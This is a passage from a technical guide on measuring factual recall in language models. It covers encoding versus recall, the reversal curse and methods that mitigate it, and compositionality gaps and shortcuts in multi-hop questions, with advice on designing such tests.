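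| Encoded, but known only with written reasoning ("recall with thinking") | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, but not known either way ("recall failure") | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Neither encoded nor known ("encoding failure") | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Not encoded, but known with written reasoning ("inference without encoding") | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The name "direct recall" is a little misleading. Here it means recall without written reasoning, and a fact qualifies only if the model also passes the reverse questions.

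The second and third rows together contain the encoded facts that a model could not recall without written reasoning. For GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, these are the quarter to a third mentioned earlier.

In the Gemma family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that larger models both store more facts and recall them better, although the researchers conclude that recall does not necessarily improve with size. Among the facts each model had encoded, the share it knew without written reasoning rose from about 6% in the smallest Gemma to 47% in the largest. Recall failures became more common because the larger models had encoded far more facts that they could fail to recall.

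### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failures are concentrated in certain kinds of fact and question. Calderon and colleagues compared the most popular fifth of facts with the least popular fifth, using page views as a rough measure of popularity. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of five points. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

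Twelve of the thirteen models, including GPT-5, recalled fewer of their encoded facts when asked reverse questions than when asked direct ones. With multiple choice, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Multiple choice cannot quite establish that. In the reverse question about Paterson's band, the options include the name Love and Money, so a model that has learned the fact only from band to bassist can start from that option, recall Paterson and match him to the name in the question. Also, one of the three wrong options is Friends Again, which the question mentions as the former band of the other members. The result does show that these models had retained something about the facts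 they failed to recall in reverse, but it doesn't show what prevents them from producing the answer.

### What written reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason before answering, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where recall had been weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two.

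Each fact concerns a single link, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In the Gemma models, which were only instructed to think step by step, reasoning may help by making the answers more varied, which produces more lucky hits. These models became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time. Greater variety does not explain the improvement in the models trained to reason, because they became more consistent and got a larger share of their eight answers right.

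In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose written reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and nearly doubled it for some. The gain was no larger on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although the complex set was small.

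Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of short factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation that a longer text allows. The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts mentioned in the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning switched off. The model did better with this list than with filler of similar length. In one case, it could name the tenth king of Nepal only after the other nine had been listed.

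Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When every checked fact in the reasoning was true, 41.4% of the final answers on the first question set were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts in the reasoning and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

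The main score for the direct tier should come from answers without written reasoning. Someone who recites nine kings to get to the tenth may not be able to recall the tenth on its own. A second score with reasoning is also useful, provided the tester records the exact prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that they do not do their best reasoning by default when recalling a fact.

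### How far the definitions produce the result

Encoding requires success on any one of two prompts, while knowledge requires success on all four questions. Some gap between the two would appear even if the prompts were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each prompt with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

share encoded = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

share known = *p*⁴

With *p* = 0.8, the model would count as having encoded 96% of the facts and as knowing 41% of them, although it did equally well on every kind of prompt.

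The same arithmetic affects the comparison of popular and rare facts. Let *p* be 0.93 for popular facts and 0.77 for rare ones. The encoding rates are then 99.5% and 94.7%, almost exactly those of Gemini-3-Pro, and the shares of facts known are 75% and 35%. The gap is five points for encoding and forty for knowledge, even though the calculation assumes no difference between storage and recall. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, which weakens the effect, and Gemini-3-Pro's actual recall gap was about half that size. Still, a narrow encoding gap alongside a wide recall gap is poor evidence that the model stored rare facts almost as well as popular ones.

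The comparison of direct and reverse questions is more reliable, because each direction has two questions and the model must pass both. It also held when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models had not encoded. Changing the threshold altered the exact shares but not the overall pattern. Even when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts.

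Wording appeared to make no difference. None of the 104 statistical comparisons between the close and conversational versions of a question was significant after correction for the number of tests. But these tests compared overall success rates, so they would not detect a model that passed one version for half the facts and the other version for a different half. The "all four" rule is meant to detect that inconsistency.

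A harder problem is that completing a passage may involve inference even without written reasoning. The passages average 116 words, and each narrows the range of plausible answers. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that looked easy to guess, which reduces the problem but doesn't measure it. A tester could measure it by giving the passages to a model that cannot have learned the facts, such as one trained before the events took place, because that model would have to get any correct answers from the passage.

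### Why varied training text matters

To avoid the uncertainties of real facts, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half, for whom the models had been trained only on the biographies.

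When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, raised that average considerably, with 33% accuracy. Using larger models, training for up to 1,350 passes through the text and trying many fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Without the shuffling, it reached only 41%.

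To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the models' internal activity at different points in a biography. In models trained on single biographies, the classifiers could barely detect the employer until the word just before it, where their accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. These models had evidently tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university. In models trained on the varied biographies, the classifiers could identify the employer as soon as the model had read the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so a model can use what it has stored to answer only if it has tied the employer to the name alone.

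The model trained on single biographies can complete each passage, so it has encoded nearly all its facts by Calderon and colleagues' definition, yet it can recall very few of them when questioned. This is good evidence that recall failures are real and not just a product of the "any" and "all" rules. Calderon and colleagues suggest addressing such failures with improvements after pretraining, but in this experiment no amount of practice with questions repaired them. The experiment also has a clear case of inference from a passage. Everyone worked in the city where their employer had its headquarters, so a model could complete "She was employed in" from the company's name without learning anything about the person.

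A model's success with one fact can also depend on how the training text presented other facts, which matters for test design. Mixing the questions about half the people into the original training, instead of saving them for later, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with varied biographies, accuracy on people with just one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models were small and were trained only on biographies, so these percentages will not carry over to a large model already trained on web text, but the warning about uniform training sentences probably will.

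### Running the direct tier

A tester who writes the training text should therefore state each fact in several ways and save other wordings for the questions. These versions can all name the same entity first, so that the text never states the fact in reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies always began with the person's name, and "Tolland directs Harrow Observatory" can likewise be reworded as "Tolland runs Harrow Observatory" or "Tolland is in charge of Harrow Observatory". A tester who wants to test a company's documents as they stand should leave the text alone, but a failure may then be due to how the documents are written. Practice questions should be about other entities, so that the model learns how to respond without seeing the tested facts.

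Each question needs several samples. With eight per question, Calderon and colleagues could estimate the share of facts passed to within about half a percentage point across 2,150 facts, but the result for any single fact is far less certain. A model that fails every attempt might still succeed if given more. Xia and colleagues calculate that a model which produces the right word in 10% of its attempts will miss it ten times in a row 35% of the time, and twenty times in a row 12% of the time. When they gave models twenty more attempts at English words the models had failed to produce, 11% of the words appeared.

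Counting any single success as a pass causes the opposite error. A model that picks at random among the three observatories in the example has a 96% chance of naming the right one at least once in eight attempts. It has only a 9% chance of naming the right one in more than half of them, so a majority rule is much safer. Neither rule protects against a model that gives the same observatory in every attempt, since that model will still pass a third of the questions.

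The simplest baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer. For the workplaces in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, this was 13.7%, because so many of the companies had their headquarters in New York. Another baseline is the untrained model's score on the pretest. If the trained model gets practice questions, the untrained one should get them too, because otherwise part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form. In the experiment by He and colleagues, both the Wikidata-trained models and the original ones got about 11,400 practice questions.

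Testers should fix the threshold for a pass before anyone sees the results, because no value is correct in itself and they could otherwise pick one that favours the conclusion they prefer. More than half of the gradable answers is a reasonable default. Facts near the threshold will pass in some runs and fail in others, so it helps to set a middle band in advance as well. Xia and colleagues counted a word as known if at least six of twenty samples contained it and as failed only if none did, and they excluded the words in between from the comparison. With eight samples, a tester might count six or more correct answers as a pass and two or fewer as a failure, and report separately how many facts fell between.

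## Testing reverse recall

When a model answers the direct question about a fact correctly but fails the reverse one, the most obvious possible cause is the direction of the question. To test this, researchers train a model on invented facts stated in one order, then ask about them in both directions.

### Facts taught in one order

Berglund and colleagues did this with GPT-3 and a set of fictional celebrities. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Thirty facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training text gave each fact in 30 wordings, all in the same order, and the test used new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got these results:

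| Order in the training text | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers counted only exact matches, which are easier with a name than with a long description, so the fairest comparison is between questions that ask for the same kind of answer. When the answer was a name, the model was right 96.7% of the time if it had learned the fact with the description first, and never if it had learned it with the name first. When the answer was a description, the model was right 50.0% of the time if it had learned the fact with the name first, and 0.1% of the time if it had learned it with the description first.

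A model that scores zero may still have learned something, because training may have made the correct name more probable without making it the most probable. To test this, Berglund and colleagues gave the model each description from the name-first facts and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, each trained three times, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. The runs share the same 30 facts, so this doesn't show that training made the correct name less likely, but there is no sign of a weak reverse link either.

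Reverse accuracy stayed near zero despite several attempts to raise it. The training text included a third group of facts stated in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. The researchers also varied the training settings, tried a Llama model, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents.

The researchers found the same pattern with instructions. They wrote 1,100 questions with set answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". Some Llama-1 models learned the pairs from instructions that put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), and others from instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also showed the question followed by its answer, so the models had many examples of how to follow the instructions. On the other 100 pairs,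 models with question-first instructions scored above 80%, and models with answer-first instructions scored below 7%. The few correct answers from the answer-first models were probably luck, since a model can sometimes be right by giving any trained answer that suits the question.

### Why the celebrity test is weaker evidence

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that a model had learned during pretraining. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, counting a single correct answer as a success. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

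The two percentages cover different sets of facts. The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents, while the 33% is a share of the pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied, on which its score for naming the parent is 100% by construction. Selecting facts this way creates a gap even if the model is equally good in both directions. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, in either direction. If the tester keeps only the pairs for which the model named the parent, the model will score 100% on parents and 50% on children. Selecting pairs by the question about the child would reverse those scores.

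The selection of pairs is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models also named parents far more often than children, and they were not used to choose the pairs. The Llama-1 results also count against the idea that GPT-4 was merely declining to identify private individuals, since those models were not trained to refuse such requests. But using GPT-4 to choose the pairs probably still favoured facts that the web states with the celebrity first.

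The larger problem is that outsiders don't know what text the models were trained on. Berglund and colleagues suppose that the pretraining text rarely named the parent before the child, but they could not check, and they call their conclusions from this experiment tentative. The question about Tom Cruise's mother also starts from a name that occurs in far more documents than the name in the question about Pfeiffer's son. A model might struggle with the less common name whichever name came first in the training text.

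### What next-token training changes

The training objective suggests a simple explanation for the failure. Take the shortest possible training text, the word "Tolland" followed by the word "Harrow". Suppose a very simple model keeps a score *s*(*y* | *x*) for every word *y* that might follow a word *x*, and turns the scores into probabilities like this:

p(*y* | *x*) = exp *s*(*y* | *x*) / Σ_z exp *s*(*z* | *x*)

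Training tries to make p(Harrow | Tolland) larger. With a step size of η, one training step has three effects:

- *s*(Harrow | Tolland) rises by η × (1 − p(Harrow | Tolland)).
- *s*(*z* | Tolland) falls by η × p(*z* | Tolland), for every other word *z*.
- *s*(*z* | Harrow) stays the same, for every word *z*.

After many steps, p(Harrow | Tolland) approaches 1. The reverse probability, p(Tolland | Harrow), depends only on scores that training has not changed. If all scores began at zero and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, this probability stays at 1 in 50,000 however long training continues. Training on a full sentence also teaches the model to predict "Tolland", but only from the words before it, which do not include "Harrow".

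*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves this for a one-layer model, building on a 2024 result by Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and others. Large models use the same weights for many facts instead of keeping a separate number for every pair of words, so learning a fact in one direction could in principle affect the other. Berglund and colleagues point out that after learning a fact in one order, a good learner would raise the probability of the reverse order, because people often state a fact both ways. But the training objective does not reward the model for making this change, and it did not happen in their experiments.

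Another possible explanation is that the model hasn't learned what the inverse relation means. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on sentences generated from a knowledge graph. For some families, the training text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for the test families it included only the statement about the father. To answer "Who is the son of A?" for a test family, the model must understand that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the answer, B, still comes after A, as in training. Accuracy on such questions peaked above 95%. It was far lower on "Who is the father of B?", which repeats the trained relation but reverses the order of the names. The gap was much the same for symmetric relations such as "is a friend of", whose inverse uses the same words.

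Order was therefore the problem in these models, and the result also affects how a tester labels questions. After training on "Mira Tolland directs Harrow Observatory", the question "Which observatory has Tolland as its director?" looks inverted but is still direct, because it gives Tolland and asks for the observatory, the same order as in training. Zhu and colleagues also trained their models on people's jobs in both orders, and the gap between the two kinds of question almost disappeared, though this training had made both kinds direct. They did not measure the gap in a pretrained model.

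Some evidence suggests that order matters in pretraining too. In a 2023 study cited by Berglund and colleagues, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influenced models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt gave A and the model continued with B, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with B before A. The estimates depend on a series of approximations, and the models are private.

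The failure occurs only when a model must recall the fact from its weights. When Berglund and colleagues put the celebrity statement in GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples of the task, reverse accuracy was 100% for every model size and both orders, except for one score of 96.7%. The models could evidently interpret reverse questions.

### Making the first entity a target

If models fail at reverse recall because training never requires them to predict A from B, then training that does require it should fix the failure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with masked training, in which the model must fill in hidden words. One method used models such as BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap. The other kept next-token prediction but placed a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence, so that the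 model could use later words to predict earlier ones. In both methods, the test facts appeared in only one order during training, while many other facts appeared in both orders.

| Test set | Masked model | Next-token model with masked copies | Either method, if the first entity is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal (abstract symbols) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
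| Fictional Celebrity (the invented facts used with GPT-3) | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on all three tests. The last column is the most informative. Models in that condition saw both entities and filled in other gaps, but never had to predict the entity that came first in the training sentence, and they lost all ability to answer reverse questions. The first two columns are harder to compare with each other because, outside the symbolic test, the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other was Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

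Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried the opposite restriction, leaving the second entity visible throughout masked training and never training the model to predict it. The model then failed even on direct questions, although the right answer was in its input at every step. This result matters for fine-tuning on questions and answers, because many pipelines train the model to predict only the answers. The model may then not learn to produce a name that occurs only in the questions.

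Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether the successful models had learned one fact that they could use in either direction or two separate facts. They compared the models' internal activity just before the models supplied the missing entity. If the two directions shared one representation, the activity for a fact and its reverse should have been similar, but it remained far apart. A simple classifier also found no consistent change that turned a fact into its reverse. The researchers conclude that the two directions behave like separate entries. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy results because the distances are averages over 20 facts, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, and the two analyses disagree about which method groups facts by their first entity.

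### Training on reversed text

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* keeps next-token prediction but changes the training text. The model trains on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing the order of all the words would turn "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the better versions of the method either keep names intact or cut the passage into random segments and reverse only the order of the segments.

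On the fictional celebrities, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model scored 0% when asked to supply the name for a fact it had learned name first. Fine-tuning on reversed text that kept names intact raised this to 89.7%, and keeping random segments of up to 25 tokens intact raised it to 99.0%. For facts learned description first, where the reverse answer is a description, the score rose from 4.0% to 6.0% with intact names and to 70.0% with random segments. Keeping only names intact probably helped less here because the reversal still scrambles the descriptions. Accuracy on direct recall hardly changed.

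The gains in pretraining were much smaller. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way named the celebrity when given the parent 0.9% of the time on the first attempt. Training with reversed text that kept some names intact, using the same amount of computation, raised this to 3.6%. With ten attempts, the score rose from 3.9% under the usual training to 10.4%. Half the computation goes to reversed text, however, and on standard benchmarks the reverse-trained models did slightly worse than a model that had used the same computation on twice as much ordinary text.

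The same paper repeats a harder test from *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), by Allen-Zhu and Li, who had again invented biographies of 100,000 people, each beginning with the person's full name. The questions gave some or all of the details and asked for the name, a task known as inverse search. The models practised on such questions about half the people, but this did not teach them to answer questions about the other half. After ordinary training, they got 0.0% of those right, even when the question supplied all six details.

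Reversed text with intact names raised that score to 99.0%, but accuracy stayed at zero when the question gave only a birth date. In the reversed biographies the name comes after all the other details, so the model associates it with all of them together and cannot recall it from one. Shared birthdays, if there were any, would not explain a score of zero. The same models could almost never give a surname on its own (0.3%), because they had learned to produce it only after the first name. A tester who asks for the surname alone could therefore mistake a problem with the answer format for a failure of reverse recall.

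### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model writes text by filling in gaps in any order, whereas a next-token model writes from left to right. During training, the diffusion model learns to restore randomly hidden words. If "A" is hidden in "A is B", the model learns to predict A with B on the right. A reverse question has the form "B is …", with B on the left, so the training objective alone does not explain why learning to predict A in the first case should help the model answer the reverse question.

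*A Theoretical Analysis* offers an explanation for models with a single layer. In such a model, the word B adds the following amount to the score of the answer A:

attention to B × *s*(A | B)

The attention depends on B's position relative to the gap, but in most modern designs *s*(A | B) does not, so the model uses the same stored number for both the training example and the reverse question. The researchers checked this by training one-layer models on pairs of symbols in a single order. Reverse accuracy was between 34% and 56%, depending on sequence length, compared with 0% for a next-token model. At one length, they varied only how the model represents position. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a scheme that mixes position into the stored information, 43.1% with the scheme most current models use, and 99.8% with one that only adds a penalty for distance.

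Despite this sharing, the two directions of a fact remain separate, because *s*(B | A), the number needed to answer the direct question, is distinct from *s*(A | B). The theory is therefore compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

Full-sized diffusion models show a similar advantage in reverse recall. The researchers fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and three next-token models on facts stated in one order. On T-REx, a set of triples, the diffusion models answered 81.5% and 35.0% of the reverse questions correctly, and the next-token models answered between 0% and 2.8%. After training on sentences that went from parent to child, the diffusion models scored 48.3% and 50.0% on reverse questions, and the next-token models scored between 0.5% and 15.9%. The diffusion models had no advantage on direct questions, where they scored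 76.7% and 62.0% and the two Qwen next-token models scored 89.9% and 99.0%.

The proof covers only the change of position. It does not explain how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent", or what stops it from reversing a statement that has no valid reverse. Diffusion models still fail on some reverse questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to links that the architecture can represent but a given question does not activate. An engineer who edits a fact through one wording may find that the reverse question still gets the old answer.

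### The identity bridge

Masked training and reversed text both make the model predict A from a text that contains B. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to get reverse answers without doing so. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of statement:

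- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

No statement leads from Bob to Alice, and the last two add no information about who is married to whom. Yet when the researchers asked for Bob's wife, the model was right about half the time, whereas a model trained on the marriages alone was almost never right. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to give the same name for "Alice's husband" and for "Bob" and comes to treat them alike, so what it has learned about the wife of one carries over to the other. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer model.

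The method is fragile. The model can also learn to copy the name it has just read, and so reply that the wife of Bob is Bob. When Ma and colleagues used the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model learned this shortcut and no reverse answers. Success also fell as names got longer, from close to 100% for one-token names (which were numbers) to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Changing one training setting, the penalty on large weights, moved accuracy between 12% and 55%. The experiment shows that a model can learn reverse answers without any reversed text, so a tester can't rule out training in the second direction just by searching the documents for B followed by A.

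### A missing link or one that is hard to reach

When a model fails a reverse question, it may never have stored a link from B to A, or it may have stored one but be unable to use it when asked. A missing link needs further training, but a better prompt or some written reasoning might be enough for the model to use an existing one.

The strongest evidence that the reverse link is missing comes from newly taught facts. After GPT-3 had learned the name-first facts, the correct name was no more likely than a random one in reverse tests, whereas even a weak link should have made it somewhat more likely. The masked-training experiments also support this, because removing just one kind of prediction eliminated every reverse answer.

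Other results with newly taught facts seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) taught six open chat models about the same fictional celebrities, then asked open-ended and four-option questions. They scored each open-ended answer by how many of the correct answer's words it contained. The table gives the range across the six models. Random guesses on the four-option questions would be right 25% of the time.

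| Order in training | Question | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Direct (gives the name) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Reverse (gives the description) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Direct (gives the description) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse (gives the name) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The models could hardly ever produce the name for a name-first fact, but they could usually pick it out. Lin and colleagues conclude that models learn that the name and the description belong together but struggle to recall the fact backwards.

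The success with options does not require a link from the description to the name, though, for the same reason as in the question about Paterson's band. By Bayes' rule,

p(A | B) ∝ p(A) × p(B | A)

so a model that can try each candidate A and see how strongly it predicts B can find the right one with forward links alone. An open question provides no list of candidates to try.

The description-first results support this account. The models could produce these names unaided, but they did little better than guessing when they had to pick them from four options. Multiple choice is usually easier than open recall, but here it understated what the models knew. To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. In at least 70% of cases, the sentence they wrote began with a name. A model that starts from the name can use a fact it learned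 name-first, but if it learned the description first, it can't recall the description from the name. Neither longer training nor practice on multiple-choice questions about other people changed this.

For facts from pretraining, Calderon and colleagues take their multiple-choice and written-reasoning results as signs that the link from B to A exists. But a model with only forward links, from A to B, could also produce both results by checking candidates for A, which multiple-choice questions supply and a reasoning model can propose itself. GPT-5 answered most reverse questions without reasoning, however, so the reverse link surely exists for many of these facts, quite possibly because the pretraining text gave them in both orders.

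The evidence therefore suggests that when a next-token model has been trained on a fact in only one order, the reverse link is missing. When the training text is unknown, a failure could mean that the link is missing or weak, and the published results do not show which. The model's written reasoning would help to distinguish the two. If the model lists several people and checks what each of them directs, it is working forwards, but if it gives the right name immediately, it probably already had a reverse link.

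### Controls for a reverse test

The tester needs to know the order in which the training text names the entities in each fact, which the log of entity order records. The log should also record the training method, because masked training, reversed passages and identity statements can all teach the second direction even if no ordinary sentence states the fact in reverse. The order is unknown for a commercial model, so a lower reverse score can show only that the model does worse on one kind of question.

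Each reverse question also needs a single correct answer. If it asks for the observatory in a town that has several, a model with perfect memory could still be marked wrong. The tester should check that the model understands the question by asking it again with the fact in the prompt. If the model still fails, the problem is the wording or the answer format. The main reverse score should cover only facts that passed the direct tier, chosen before the tester sees any reverse results. The lesson of the celebrity test applies here, because a fact that only just passed the direct tier may have passed by luck, which makes the drop in the reverse tier look larger than it is. Running the direct questions a second time and using the second score for the comparison removes this bias.

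When open accuracy is near zero, the probability of the correct name can show whether the model has learned anything at all. For *n* facts, let Aᵢ be the correct name for the description or entity Bᵢ. The tester computes the log-probability of every name after every question and takes

advantage = average over *i* of [ log p(Aᵢ | Bᵢ) − average over *j* ≠ *i* of log p(Aⱼ | Bᵢ) ]

Every name serves once as the right answer and *n* − 1 times as a wrong one, so common or short names do not bias the result. An advantage of zero means that the question does not make the model favor the correct name over the others. With natural logarithms, an advantage of 0.7 means that the correct name is typically about twice as likely as the others. The wrong names must come from the same training set, because fine-tuning makes all the trained names more probable, and the correct name could outscore an outside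 name even without reverse recall. With only 30 facts, a small advantage could go undetected, so the tester should report the margin of error along with the average. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

The tester should ask every reverse question in both open and multiple-choice form and report the scores separately. The open score measures whether the model can produce the answer unaided. A model that fails the open question but picks the correct name from options drawn from the same training set has retained the fact in some form, possibly only in the forward direction. A multiple-choice score no better than chance does not prove the fact is absent, as the description-first celebrities show. The tester should shuffle the options each time, since some models tend to choose a particular position.

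Finally, the two entities in each fact should be equally familiar. Models recall rare facts less well than popular ones, so a difference in familiarity could be mistaken for a reversal curse. With invented facts, each name should occur in the same number of documents and have about the same number of tokens. Real facts are harder to balance. A tester can choose pairs whose Wikipedia pages get similar numbers of views, such as a married couple who are both well known, and leave out pairs like a film star and a parent who is known only through the star.

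## Writing multi-hop questions that cannot be answered by a shortcut

A model may get a two-hop question wrong only because it lacks one of the two facts. A right answer can also mislead, because the model can reach "Velsk" in several ways without recalling that Mira Tolland directs Harrow Observatory.

### Composability and the compositionality gap

So that missing facts don't affect the result, testers count only the multi-hop questions whose single facts the model can recall. Composability is the share of those questions that the model answers correctly, and the compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong. Press and colleagues, who named the gap, tested the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap did not shrink as the models grew, because the larger models improved faster on single facts than on the combined questions, according to *Multi-Step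 Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024).

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define the gap using functions. If *f* maps a book to its author and *g* maps an author to their birth year, the right answer to the two-hop question about a book *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). A case belongs to the gap if the model can get from *x* to *f*(*x*) and from *f*(*x*) to *g*(*f*(*x*)), but not directly from *x* to *g*(*f*(*x*)). They found a gap in every model they tested, although in the Llama 3 family it fell from 72% to 39% as model size increased.

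Some papers use the same name for the plain drop from single-fact accuracy to multi-hop accuracy, which is harder to interpret. The model in the earlier example recalled 70% of each kind of fact and both facts for 49% of the questions, so it would show a drop of 21 points even if it combined every pair of facts it recalled.

The T5 experiment by Misra and colleagues shows how much two-hop scores depend on knowing the single facts. Fine-tuning the larger model on the triples raised its single-fact score from 9% to 44%, but its two-hop score only rose from 12.9% to 13.5%. Misra and colleagues attribute this to an inability to chain memorised facts. They may be right, but if the gaps in the model's knowledge are unrelated, it knew both facts for only about 19% of the two-hop questions after fine-tuning, so its score had little room to improve. Oddly, before fine-tuning, the model scored higher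 on two-hop questions than on single-fact ones, though it could hardly have known both facts for more than 9% of them. At least some of its correct two-hop answers must have come from something other than combining two facts.

One correct answer is also weak evidence that a model knows a fact. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) required a correct answer to the sub-question on its own, and also consistent, correct answers when they asked about the same fact in several wordings. Their problems involve comparing or ordering dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, so there is no bridge entity, but the difficulty is the same. The consistency rule removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed on the sub-questions alone. Without this rule, the overall failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model, which suggests that some apparent failures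 to combine facts were really failures of recall.

The rule also revealed a difference between three models with almost the same recall (88–90%), which failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-date comparisons. These figures come from only 17 to 25 cases per model, so the ranking is more believable than the exact percentages.

### Ways to be right without combining the facts

Conditioning on known facts deals with undeserved failures. It does nothing about undeserved successes, which the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes as frequent. Here are four ways in which a model could correctly answer "In which town is the observatory that Tolland directs?" by a shortcut:

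| Shortcut | What it would look like here |
|---|---|
| The first and last entities appeared together in training | Another document mentions Tolland's flat in Velsk |
| The answer is the commonest of its type | Two of the three observatories are in Velsk |
| A name gives the answer away | The director's name is Mira Velskaya |
| The model memorised the whole question | The training text contains the question and its answer |

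Researchers have found shortcuts in reading tests, where the prompt supplies the facts. One question in HotpotQA, a crowd-written question set, asks what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The model is meant to first identify the father as Peter Schmeichel. But only one of the supplied documents mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer without working out who the father is. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 questions meant to require a bridge entity. When they added decoy documents with a similar fact about someone else, one standard model's score fell from 42% to 27%.

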